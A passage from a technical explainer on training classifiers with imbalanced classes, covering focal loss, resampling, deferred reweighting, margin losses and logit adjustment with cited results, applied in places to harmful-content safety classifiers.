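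Focal loss helps less in long-tailed recognition, where the problem is rare classes rather than many easy background examples. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports 38.4% accuracy with focal loss on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, against 38.3% with ordinary training, and a tie on CIFAR-10. The focal loss formula doesn't include class sizes, so it weights equally hard examples the same whether their class is common or rare. Lin and colleagues added a class weight to the version they used.

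A robust loss reduces the influence of examples with large errors, and "Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" describes focal loss as doing the opposite. Focal loss therefore tends to emphasise mislabelled examples, which makes it risky for a rare harmful class whose labels nobody has audited.

### What repeated examples teach

Class-balanced sampling on ImageNet-LT draws about 116 images per class in each epoch. Over 90 epochs, the network sees each image in the smallest class about 2,000 times and each image in the largest class about eight times. It can reduce its loss on the smallest class by memorising the five images, including their backgrounds, without learning anything that helps it recognise new images of that class.

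Shi and colleagues found that the harm from repeating rare-class images depends on what the images contain besides the labeled object. On handwritten digits, where the images contain little else, class-balanced sampling at an imbalance ratio of 100 raised accuracy on the rarest digits from 0% to 77.7% and lowered accuracy on the most common ones by only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs usually include a background and other objects, the same method at the same ratio lowered few-shot accuracy from 8.8% to 6.2% and overall accuracy from 39.1% to 34.1%.

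To test this explanation, Shi and colleagues coloured the digits. They gave each image of the five most common digits one of ten colours at random, and gave each rare digit a single colour. Class-balanced sampling now did worse than ordinary sampling on both common and rare digits, as expected if the network had learned to associate a colour with a rare digit. But they also flipped labels in the coloured version with a probability of one in four, so some of the damage may come from repeating wrong labels.

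Text has irrelevant context too. Suppose all 50 examples of a rare harm come from one testing exercise and open with the same role-play instruction. If resampling repeats these examples thousands of times during training, the classifier may learn to flag the instruction and miss the same requests when they appear without it.

The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose, context-shift augmentation, puts tail examples into new surroundings. It trains two classifiers on top of shared deep layers, one with ordinary sampling and one with class-balanced sampling. When the first classifier is confident about an image, the method computes which regions drove its decision and treats the rest as background. It stores the image with a mask $M$, whose values are near 1 in the background and near 0 on the object. The second classifier then trains on rare images blended with these backgrounds:

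$$x_{\text{new}} = \lambda M \odot x_{\text{stored}} + (1-\lambda M)\odot x_{\text{rare}}.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the blend. The new image keeps the rare label. Only the second classifier makes predictions after training.

The method reached 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, compared with 34.1% for class-balanced sampling alone. On ImageNet-LT with a ResNet-50, it raised overall accuracy from 41.6% to 49.1% and few-shot accuracy from 5.8% to 24.1%, while many-shot accuracy fell from 64.0% to 62.5%. Some of the gain may come from the ordinary sampling that also trains the shared layers. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be to place rare harmful requests among the greetings, formats and topics of ordinary traffic, then check that each request is still harmful in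 its new setting.

### Large weights and unstable training

Reweighting avoids the extra copies, but it makes training uneven. With the earlier classes of 5,000 and 50 examples and inverse-frequency weights of 1 and 100, a batch of 64 random examples contains no rare example about half the time. When it contains exactly one, that example carries 61% of the batch's total weight, so it largely determines the model's update at that step. Effective-number weights with $\beta = 0.999$ reduce its share to about 24%. Class-balanced sampling would put about 32 rare examples in every batch, which makes the updates smoother but brings back the repetition.

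In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) reached this limit. They wanted weights more extreme than inverse frequency, but in their first experiments they had to use the most extreme ones that still trained stably. They also warn that rescaling the weights within each batch can destabilise training when a batch has no examples from one of the groups, so they divide by the average weight over the whole training set instead.

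Weights that increase as the model's confidence falls are even riskier, because they can grow without limit. *Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning* (Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues, 2026) combines class frequency and confidence in a formula that keeps every weight between about 0.37 and 2.72.

### Why weights lose their effect

Modern networks can usually fit their training data perfectly, and this undermines class weights even when training is stable. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes. Let $g_i$ be the distance of example $i$ from the decision boundary, positive if the example is on the correct side, and let $R$ be the overall size of the classifier's parameters. The difference between the example's two logits is then $R g_i$, and its weighted loss is

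$$w_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-R g_i}\big).$$

Once the boundary separates the classes, every $g_i$ is positive. Training can then lower every loss at once by increasing $R$ without moving the boundary, so $R$ keeps growing. For large $R$, the loss is approximately

$$w_i\,e^{-R g_i} = e^{-R\,\left(g_i - \frac{\ln w_i}{R}\right)}.$$

A weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $\ln w_i / R$. For a weight of 256, that is 0.55 when $R$ is 10 but only 0.0055 when $R$ is 1,000. As $R$ grows, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the loss, and the boundary settles where the gap between the two classes is widest, which depends only on where the examples lie. Wang and colleagues explain that a weight of 3 is the same as three copies of an example in the same place, and extra copies do not change the width of the gap. The same reasoning applies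 to oversampling.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this also happens in deep networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images that a network labelled "dog" followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs, the networks with different weights were mostly indistinguishable, agreeing with one another about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this result, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

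Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the effect of the weights faded slowly, and the models with the most extreme weights needed more than 100 epochs to stabilise. The weights will therefore still affect a safety classifier that trains for only a few epochs, but the size of the effect will depend on when training stops.

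L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect of the weighting. This fits the explanation, since the penalty keeps $R$ from growing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalise large parameters, did not help. Byrd and Lipton object that L2 is an odd way to control the weighting, because the effect of a 10:1 weight then depends on an unrelated setting.

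They also removed some of the images of one class and used weights to compensate, but the networks still favoured the larger class. A small replication, Vo's *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same at class ratios from 4:1 to 16:1. L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect in Vo's balanced dataset but made no difference in the imbalanced ones.

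### Changing the loss or stopping early

Wang and colleagues argue that the fault lies in cross-entropy, whose value shrinks exponentially as an example moves away from the boundary. They replace it, beyond a certain point, with a loss that falls only like $1/(R g_i)$. The ratio between the weighted losses of two examples is then

$$\frac{w_1/(R g_1)}{w_2/(R g_2)} = \frac{w_1\,g_2}{w_2\,g_1}.$$

$R$ cancels, so a weight of 10 still counts tenfold however long training lasts.

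They tested both losses on 5,000 cats and 500 dogs, using 80% of the images for training, and measured accuracy on equal numbers of each. Unless the table mentions early stopping, training continued well after the networks fit every training image.

| Weights on dogs and cats | Cross-entropy | Slower-falling loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| 10:1 | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| About 32:1 | 57.4% | 63.0% |
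| 10:1, early stopping | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| About 32:1, early stopping | 61.2% | 63.5% |

Weights clearly help the new loss but not fully trained cross-entropy, as the theory predicts. However, weighted cross-entropy with early stopping comes within a point of the best result. On a second dataset of face photographs, divided into four groups of very different sizes, early-stopped cross-entropy reached 84.9%, while the new loss reached at most 82.7% when trained to the end. Early stopping is the simpler fix for most developers. Wang and colleagues stopped training when weighted accuracy on validation data was highest, which requires enough rare examples to measure that accuracy.

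Another option is to discard head examples. Unlike copying or reweighting examples, this changes where the training examples lie, and Byrd and Lipton found that it shifted their networks' predictions. On the face photographs, Wang and colleagues cut the larger groups down to form a balanced set and trained with plain cross-entropy. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 43.1% to 72.1%, the highest of any method they tried, although with a standard error of 8.6 points. On the cats and dogs, the same approach scored 58.5%, slightly worse than training without any rebalancing.

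A reward model's Bradley-Terry loss also shrinks exponentially as the gap between two rewards grows. The argument should therefore apply to weighted preference pairs if training continues long after the model orders every pair correctly.

### Which groups bear the cost

Some weights depend on both the group an example belongs to and its label. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common set of fairness weights of this type. The weights make group and outcome statistically independent in the training data. For group $g$ and outcome $y$, the weight is

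$$w_{g,y} = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)} = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid g)}.$$

Suppose a group makes up a fifth of the population, and a condition affects 13.5% of that group and 10% of everyone else, or 10.7% of people overall. Positive cases in the small group get a weight of about 0.79, and those in the large group get 1.07. The weights reduce the influence of positive cases in the group where they are more common.

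In 3,000 simulated datasets with these proportions, weighting raised the share of positive cases that a logistic regression missed in the small group from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 group members. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the rise in the small group's miss rate. When the group with more cases was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2 points. The weights pull each group's predictions towards the overall prevalence, which is closer to the larger group's prevalence. The pattern held for all six types of classifier tested, and overall accuracy never changed by more than 0.1 points.

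This finding does not carry over directly to ordinary inverse-frequency class weights, which multiply every harmful example by the same factor, whatever its group, and so do not pull the groups towards a common prevalence. It is relevant to a developer who weights by group and label together, perhaps to stop a toxicity classifier from flagging comments that merely mention a religion. Such weights may make the classifier miss more toxic comments that mention the religion if toxicity really is more common among them, but may correct a bias if annotators wrongly marked harmless mentions as toxic. Ionescu and colleagues simulated only accurate labels, gave the classifiers each person's group as an input and used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so the size of the effect in a text classifier could be quite different. They recommend checking each group's error rates before and after reweighting, and suggest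 separate thresholds where the goal is to equalise miss rates.

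## Applying weights late in training

Class weights can do damage early in training, and they lose much of their effect by the end of a long run. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) proposed leaving the weights out until the last stage of training, a schedule called deferred reweighting. They paired it with a new loss that trains the network to classify rare examples by a wider margin.

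### The schedule

Image networks usually train at a high learning rate for most of the run and then at a much lower one. Deferred reweighting switches losses when the rate falls:

1. Train all layers on the data as it comes, with every example weighted equally, until the late drop in the learning rate.
2. Lower the learning rate.
3. Apply inverse-frequency class weights, rescaled to average 1.
4. Continue training all layers with the weighted loss until the end of the run.

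On CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues began applying the weights at epoch 160 of 200, when the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its earlier value. On iNaturalist 2018, they began at epoch 60 of 90. Because the learning rate is so low in this second stage, training mostly shifts the boundaries between classes and changes the representation only slightly. Class-balanced sampling in the second stage worked about as well as weights.

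The low learning rate matters. Kang and colleagues took a network trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-LT and retrained all its layers with rebalanced data. It reached 46.3% accuracy at the full learning rate and 48.8% at a tenth of that rate. Nearly all of the difference came from the many-shot classes, where accuracy was 55.4% at the full rate and 61.9% at the lower one.

### Evidence that early weights harm the representation

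Cao and colleagues tested the representation separately from the classifier on top of it. They used a version of CIFAR-10 with step imbalance, in which five classes have 5,000 images each and the other five have 50 each. They trained one network normally, one with class weights and one with class-balanced sampling, and stopped all three just before the learning rate dropped. They then fitted a new linear classifier to each network's representation, using balanced data, and measured the classifier's error rate on other balanced data. The error rate was lowest with the representation from the normally trained network.

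At that point in training, the ordinary network's balanced error was no lower than the other two networks', and sometimes slightly higher. A developer who compared the schedules halfway through a run could therefore reject applying the weights late just before it began to help.

Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification*, found theoretical support in a simplified two-class problem. In one case, training without rebalancing gave the best features regardless of the loss or classifier. The result depends on a symmetry in the loss and the problem, and real data may not have it. Their calculation also uses a method from statistical physics that is not mathematically rigorous.

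Researchers explain the harm in two ways. *From SMOTE to Mixup for Deep Imbalanced Classification* (2023) attributes it to early overfitting on the rare classes. *A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning* (2023) attributes it to underfitting on the common classes, which a network weighted from the start never learns to fit well. In its experiments, networks trained with deferred weighting fit the training data well for both common and rare classes. The two explanations may both be right, since Cao and colleagues saw overfitting on rare classes with early resampling and underfitting with early reweighting. They acknowledged that they could not fully explain in theory why deferral works.

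### A wider margin for the rare class

The companion loss starts from the margin of an example, which is the logit of its true class minus the highest logit of any other class. Let $m_j$ be the smallest margin among the $n_j$ training examples of class $j$, and suppose the network classifies all of them correctly. A standard result in learning theory bounds the error on new examples of that class by a quantity that grows with

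$$\frac{1}{m_j\sqrt{n_j}}.$$

A class with few examples can make up for its small $n_j$ with a larger margin. But with two classes, moving the boundary away from one moves it towards the other, so the sum $m_1 + m_2 = M$ stays fixed. For the balanced error, the best position for the boundary minimises

$$\frac{1}{m_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{(M-m_1)\sqrt{n_2}}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m_1$ to zero gives

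$$\frac{1}{m_1^2\sqrt{n_1}} = \frac{1}{m_2^2\sqrt{n_2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m_2}{m_1} = \left(\frac{n_1}{n_2}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Each class's margin should therefore be proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$, where $n_j$ is the number of examples in class $j$. With 5,000 examples in one class and 50 in the other, the rare class's margin is $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times as large as the common class's, or about 76% of the sum of the two margins.

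The label-distribution-aware margin loss builds these margins into cross-entropy by subtracting a handicap $\Delta_y$ from the true class's logit during training:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{s_y-\Delta_y}}{e^{s_y-\Delta_y}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s_j}}, \qquad \Delta_j = \frac{C}{n_j^{1/4}}.$$

The network gets a low loss only if the correct class's score exceeds the others by more than the handicap, which is largest for the rarest class. Cao and colleagues scale the representation and each column of $W$ to length 1 so that margins are comparable across classes. They choose $C$ so that the largest handicap is 0.5 on CIFAR and 0.3 on iNaturalist.

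The exponent is less certain than the derivation suggests. It minimises an upper bound on the error, and the error itself may behave differently. Cao and colleagues note that a tighter bound, which may hold for large networks, would give an exponent of $-1/3$ and a ratio of about 4.6 in the same example. They derived the rule only for two classes and then extended it to more.

The test set doesn't have to be balanced either. If $n'_j$ is the number of examples of class $j$ expected in use, the margin for that class becomes proportional to $(n'_j/n_j)^{1/4}$. If harmful requests make up the same share of a safety classifier's inputs in use as in training, both classes would then have equal margins, unless the developer had a reason to treat misses as worse than false alarms.

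### Results on images

The table shows error rates on balanced validation data for CIFAR-10 with step imbalance and for iNaturalist 2018. The early weights are effective-number weights, combined with focal loss in the iNaturalist test.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.7% | 42.9% |
| Weights from the start | 38.1% | 38.9% |
| Margin loss alone | 33.4% | 35.4% |
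| Deferred reweighting alone | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Margin loss with deferral | 23.1% | 32.0% |

On CIFAR-10, weights raised the error when they applied throughout training but lowered it by 8.3 points when they applied only at the end. The unequal margins also mattered. When Cao and colleagues gave every class the same margin and still applied the weights only at the end, the error was 27.7%, barely better than with no margin.

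Gains were smaller on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. At a long-tailed imbalance ratio of 100, applying the weights late lowered the error from 66.2% to 64.6%, and adding the margin loss lowered it further to 62.5%. Applying the weights from the start of training raised the error from 66.2% to 72.7%.

The CIFAR-10 results have held up. *A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning* reran the methods with five random seeds and found error rates of 35.2% for ordinary training, 27.8% for deferral and 22.2% for deferral with the margin loss. Deferral alone beat ordinary training on all eight versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding the margin loss to deferral helped on only three of the eight, all with an imbalance ratio of 100. Deferral is therefore the safer and simpler of the two ideas to borrow.

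The iNaturalist results are less reliable. Kang and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce them. The advantage of deferral alone drops from 6.6 points to 2 when it is compared with the 38.3% error they got from ordinary training. This comparison is slightly unfair to deferral, which might also have improved under their training settings.

### The test on film reviews

In their one experiment on text, Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from a set of film reviews, then trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Unlike a modern safety classifier, the network had no pretraining.

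| Training method | Error on positive reviews | Error on negative reviews | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9% | 70.8% | 36.8% |
| Resampling from the start | 7.1% | 45.9% | 26.5% |
| Weights from the start | 5.2% | 42.1% | 23.7% |
| Margin loss with deferral | 4.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

The combined method more than halved the error on the rare class and added 2 points to the error on the common one. Early weights also helped a great deal on the reviews, unlike on the heavily skewed CIFAR-10. The milder imbalance may be part of the reason, since early weights helped slightly on CIFAR-10 too when the imbalance ratio was 10. Cao and colleagues did not test deferral without the margin loss on the reviews, so the further drop in error, from 23.7% with early weights to 17.8% with the combined method, could come from the deferral or the margin loss.

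### What "late" means in a short fine-tuning run

A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained language model for one or two epochs has no obvious point at which to switch on the weights, because the learning rate often declines smoothly instead of dropping suddenly. The last fifth of the run is also short. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network trained on each rare image about 40 times after the weights were switched on, but the last fifth of a two-epoch run covers only 40% of the training set, once. If the set has 1,000 harmful examples, about 600 of them never appear in the weighted stage.

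Pretraining may also weaken the argument for waiting. The first stage is meant to learn a good representation, and a pretrained model already has one, so applying weights early may do less harm than it does to a network trained from scratch.

Waiting to apply weights could even hurt a short run, which may end before the network learns the rare classes. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but needed until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights from the start, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the delay grows with the square root of the imbalance ratio, so at a ratio of 100, rare classes take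 about ten times as long to learn as common ones. These measurements were on training images, and learning those sooner does not guarantee a better representation for new images.

No published experiment appears to compare ordinary training, early weights and deferred weights on a pretrained language model with nothing else changed. *Learning to Re-weight Examples with Optimal Transport for Imbalanced Classification* (2022) comes closest, testing the margin loss combined with deferred weights on BERT. The task was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 1,000 training examples of one class and far fewer of the other.

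| Training method | Accuracy, 1,000 to 100 | Accuracy, 1,000 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Margin loss with deferral | 71.4% | 56.4% |

Plain weights did much better than the deferred method. This is a reason not to copy the image recipe, but it is weak evidence against deferral itself. The experiment used Cao and colleagues' published code and settings, developed mainly for images. The BERT model had also already trained on 500 balanced examples of each class, which made an unweighted first stage less necessary.

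The closest equivalent of the original schedule would be an ordinary fine-tuning run, followed by a separate weighted pass over the whole dataset at a much lower learning rate. Class-balanced sampling might work better than weights in that pass, because it puts rare examples in every batch. A developer should compare this two-stage schedule with applying weights from the start, using validation data and the same total number of steps for both.

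### Correcting early and removing the correction

Some methods reverse the order. In *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning*, ValizadehAslani, Shi and colleagues (2022) first trained only BERT's last layer and its classifier with the margin loss, then fine-tuned the whole model with ordinary cross-entropy. On newsgroup posts, where ten topics had about 600 posts each and ten had 59 each, the overall F1 score was 0.677 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.715 with the margin loss throughout and 0.767 with the two stages. On film-review sentences with five positives for every negative, the two stages improved on ordinary fine-tuning by much less, from 0.882 to 0.896.

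It isn't clear that the early correction caused the improvement. ValizadehAslani and colleagues did not test a first stage with the ordinary loss, and training the top of a pretrained model before the rest may help regardless of class balance. They left a comparison with deferred reweighting to future work.

AdaPCLA, a method for generating synthetic health records, also corrects early. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPCLA*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict which diagnosis codes will appear at a patient's next visit. During training, they add a correction to the logit $s_c$ of each code:

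$$\tilde{s}_c = s_c + \alpha \log\frac{1-\pi_c}{\pi_c},$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of visits with that code. The factor $\alpha$ starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0, so the finished model works without the correction. At the start of training, this brings the predicted probability of a rare code close to one half, where small changes to the network affect it most.

The correction has to be removed gradually. A code that appears in 0.1% of visits gets a correction of about 6.9 at the start. To predict the right frequency with the correction in place, the network has to lower its own logit to about $-13.8$. Removing the correction all at once then leaves the code with a probability of about one in a million. This approach failed in an ablation on hospital records, where a fixed correction was removed only after training and the usual scores for rare codes could not be computed. Among generated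 code pairs involving rare codes, the share that also occurred in real records was 5.5% without any correction, 7.6% with a permanent one and 12.4% with gradual removal. These figures come from a single random seed, and the experiments did not include late weighting.

AdaPCLA and deferred reweighting also serve different purposes. A health-record generator should produce rare diagnoses at their true rate, so its training has to end with the ordinary loss. Deferred reweighting is meant to achieve a low balanced error and ends with a loss that favours rare classes. A safety classifier trained with deferred reweighting will tend to give higher probabilities of harm than the training frequencies justify, so its developer needs to set the threshold after the weighted stage.

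## Logit adjustment and decision thresholds

Sampling and weighting change how a classifier trains. Logit adjustment subtracts the class prior from the classifier's scores, either after training or inside the loss. It takes very little compute and follows directly from Bayes' rule, but it relies on scores that behave like probabilities.

### Subtracting the prior

Menon and colleagues start from the best possible classifier for the balanced error. If a classifier gives input $x$ the label $h(x)$, its accuracy averaged over $L$ classes is

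$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_x P(x \mid h(x)).$$

Each input adds one term to this sum, so the best label is the class with the largest $P(x \mid y)$, the one of which the input is most typical. How common the class is plays no part. Ordinary training instead estimates $P(y \mid x)$, which also contains the training prior $\pi_y$ as a factor, so the fix is to divide by it:

$$P(x \mid y) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\pi_y} \propto \frac{e^{s_y}}{\pi_y}.$$

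Taking logarithms gives the post-hoc rule, which predicts the class with the largest

$$s_y - \tau \log \pi_y, \qquad \tau = 1.$$

In the earlier example of a blurry photograph, ordinary training favours the common class by 256 to 1, a logit gap of $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$. The adjustment removes that gap, so the two classes tie.

The rule can produce large gains without retraining. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared it with ordinary predictions from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT. The adjustment raised few-shot accuracy from 8.8% to 28.2% and lowered many-shot accuracy from 66.0% to 61.4%. The network had evidently learned more about its rare classes than its ordinary predictions showed, although even with the adjustment it misclassified over 70% of their images.

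### The same correction inside the loss

The second version adds the log priors to the logits during training:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{s_y+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+\tau\log\pi_j}} = \log\Big[1+\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_y}\Big)^{\tau} e^{s_j-s_y}\Big].$$

The loss adds the terms that the post-hoc rule subtracts. During training, these terms account for how common each class is, so the logits don't need to include that information. After training, the developer drops the terms and picks the class with the highest logit. With $\tau = 1$, this loss is also called balanced softmax.

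The right-hand form shows that an example from a rare class keeps a substantial loss until the rare class's logit exceeds that of a class 100 times as common by more than $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. This margin depends on the frequencies of both classes being compared, whereas the margin in Cao and colleagues' loss depends only on the frequency of the true class.

Menon and colleagues prove that the loss with $\tau = 1$ is Fisher consistent for the balanced error: given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the expected loss also minimises the balanced error. Inverse-frequency weighting is consistent too, although the margin loss is not, so consistency is no reason to prefer logit adjustment to weighting.

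The better reason to shift the logits rather than weight the loss is that shifting helps more when networks fit their training data. In *Training Over-parameterized Models with Non-decomposable Objectives*, Narasimhan and Menon trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and made airplanes count for more than the other nine classes. All the networks fit the training images almost perfectly. Shifting the logits substantially improved the weighted accuracy on test images, while weighting the loss barely improved it.

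That advantage probably fades if training goes on long enough. With two classes, once the network fits an example by a wide margin, the adjusted loss is approximately $(\pi_j/\pi_y)\,e^{s_j-s_y}$. This is a weighted loss, and weights stop mattering as logits grow. The post-hoc rule has a similar weakness, because subtracting 5.5 changes few predictions when the logits differ by hundreds.

The adjusted loss is cross-entropy applied to $s_y + \tau\log\pi_y$. A linear classifier's loss is convex, so training with the adjusted loss should give the same predictions as training normally and then subtracting $\tau\log\pi_y$ from the scores. But deep networks have many local minima, and the added terms can lead training to a different one. Menon and colleagues measured the balanced error of both methods, with an imbalance ratio of 100 for the two CIFAR datasets.

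| Dataset | Ordinary | Post-hoc, $\tau=1$ | Post-hoc, best $\tau$ | Adjusted loss, $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 22.6% | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 58.2% | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1% | 49.7% | 49.6% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% | 33.6% |

At $\tau = 1$ the loss does slightly better than the post-hoc rule in every comparison, never by much more than two points. The post-hoc rule gives most of the benefit without retraining, so a developer who already has a trained classifier should try it first.

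### With two classes, only the threshold moves

Let $p$ be a safety classifier's probability that a text is harmful and $\pi$ the share of harmful texts in its training data. With $\tau = 1$, the post-hoc rule flags the text when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \pi.$$

The adjustment is equivalent to lowering the decision threshold from one half to the training prior. On Mishra and colleagues' corpus, where the prior is 3.66%, the balanced rule flags any example with a predicted probability above 0.0366. The threshold is this low because, at that prior, balanced error counts a missed positive 26 times as heavily as a false positive.

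With two classes, post-hoc logit adjustment shifts every text's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of the texts, AUROC, AUPRC or the recall available at any false positive rate. A developer who already sets the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate gains nothing from it. It is more useful for a classifier that chooses one of many harm categories, because it can change which category scores highest. Training with the adjusted loss could change the ranking even with two classes, but the theory gives no reason to expect the ranking to improve.

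### Moving a score to a different prevalence

The same reasoning converts a probability learned under one prior into the probability under another. For two classes it is easiest in odds, where $\pi$ is the training prior and $\pi'$ the prevalence in use:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a dataset in which half the messages are harmful, and it gives a message a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. Because the dataset was evenly split, these odds equal the likelihood ratio, so the message is 99 times as typical of harmful text as of harmless text. If only 0.1% of messages in deployment are harmful, the odds before reading the message are 1 to 999. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 99 to 999, a probability of about 0.09. About 91 of every 100 messages with this score would therefore be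 false alarms, compared with the 1 in 100 that the raw score implies.

The prior in the formula has to match the class balance in the training loss, which often differs from the balance in the dataset. The table shows this prior for a dataset in which 3.66% of the texts are harmful.

| Training method | Harmful share to use as $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66% |
| Square-root sampling | 16.3% |
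| Class-balanced sampling | 50% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 50% |
| Adjusted loss, $\tau=1$ | 50% |

### Unequal costs

Once the probability $p'$ is right for the traffic, costs enter separately. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm, or

$$p' > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, so the classifier flags the message with a corrected probability of 0.09. On the classifier's original scale, the threshold is about 0.98. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) states the same rule as a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prevalence or on how bad each error is, so a change in either moves only the threshold.

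Narasimhan and Menon extend the adjustment to many classes. If a correct prediction for class $y$ is worth $G_y$, the best label is the one with the largest $G_y P(y \mid x)$, so the post-hoc rule adds $\log G_y$ to each logit and the training loss subtracts it. Setting $G_y = 1/\pi_y$ gives ordinary logit adjustment. The value can also depend on which wrong label the classifier picks. For instance, sending a bomb threat to the spam team is worse than sending it to the harassment team. Shifting the logits is not always enough in such cases, so Narasimhan and Menon combine the shift with loss weights.

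### What the correction needs

The first requirement is calibration, which means that about 90% of texts with a score of 0.9 should be harmful under the training prior. Small errors matter a great deal near 0 and 1. In the example where half the training texts are harmful, correcting for a prevalence of 0.1% turns scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.999 into probabilities of 0.047, 0.09 and 0.50, so an error that raises a score from 0.98 to 0.99 almost doubles the corrected probability.

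The coefficient $\tau$ can correct overconfidence, a common kind of miscalibration. Predicting with $s_y - \tau\log\pi_y$ gives the same labels as dividing every logit by $\tau$ and then subtracting the log prior. If a network is overconfident, dividing by a $\tau$ above 1 shrinks its logits and can bring its probabilities closer to calibrated. This probably explains the drop from 22.6% to 19.1% on CIFAR-10, although choosing the best $\tau$ in hindsight overstates the gain.

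The correction also needs the right priors. The balanced rule requires only the training prior, which a developer can work out from the data and the training method. A rule that weights errors by their severity also requires the prevalence of each class in deployment, which is much harder to know.

Finally, the distribution of inputs within each class has to stay the same. Attackers deliberately break this condition by rewording harmful requests, and developers can break it when they rebalance the training data. Alsulaimawi points out that randomly discarding majority examples preserves the likelihood ratio on average, but creating minority examples by interpolating between real ones distorts it. Harmful prompts written by a language model probably distort it too if their style differs from that of real requests.

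Scarce data can break the condition even when nobody alters the inputs. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the adjusted loss to fine-tune CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Compared with training only a classifier on top, fine-tuning every layer raised accuracy on common classes but lowered it on rare ones. Overall accuracy was also lower with full fine-tuning, at 72.9% against 73.5% on ImageNet-LT and 46.4% against 48.5% on Places-LT, a long-tailed set of scene photographs.

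They traced the loss to the representation. Full fine-tuning separated the classes well, but in rare classes the training images ended up distributed differently from new images of the same class. Let $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ be the two distributions, and let

$$\zeta_y = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y)}{P_{\text{test}}(x \mid y)}.$$

The correct term to add to each logit during training is then $\log\pi_y + \log\zeta_y$. Logit adjustment adds only $\log\pi_y$, which assumes that $\zeta_y = 1$. When the model has fitted a few rare images too closely, $\zeta_y$ is above 1 for those images, the loss on them is smaller than it should be, and predictions shift towards other classes. Estimating $\zeta_y$ would require more examples than a rare class has.

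The photographs came from the same source in training and testing, so the label shift assumption held for the pixels and failed only in the model's representation of them. The remedy was to update only 0.1% to 2% of the weights, which gave better results than updating all of them, even when those weights were chosen arbitrarily. Developers who fully fine-tune a language model on a few dozen examples of a rare harm have reason to check for the same effect by comparing scores on training examples with scores on held-out examples from the same category.

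### Correcting twice

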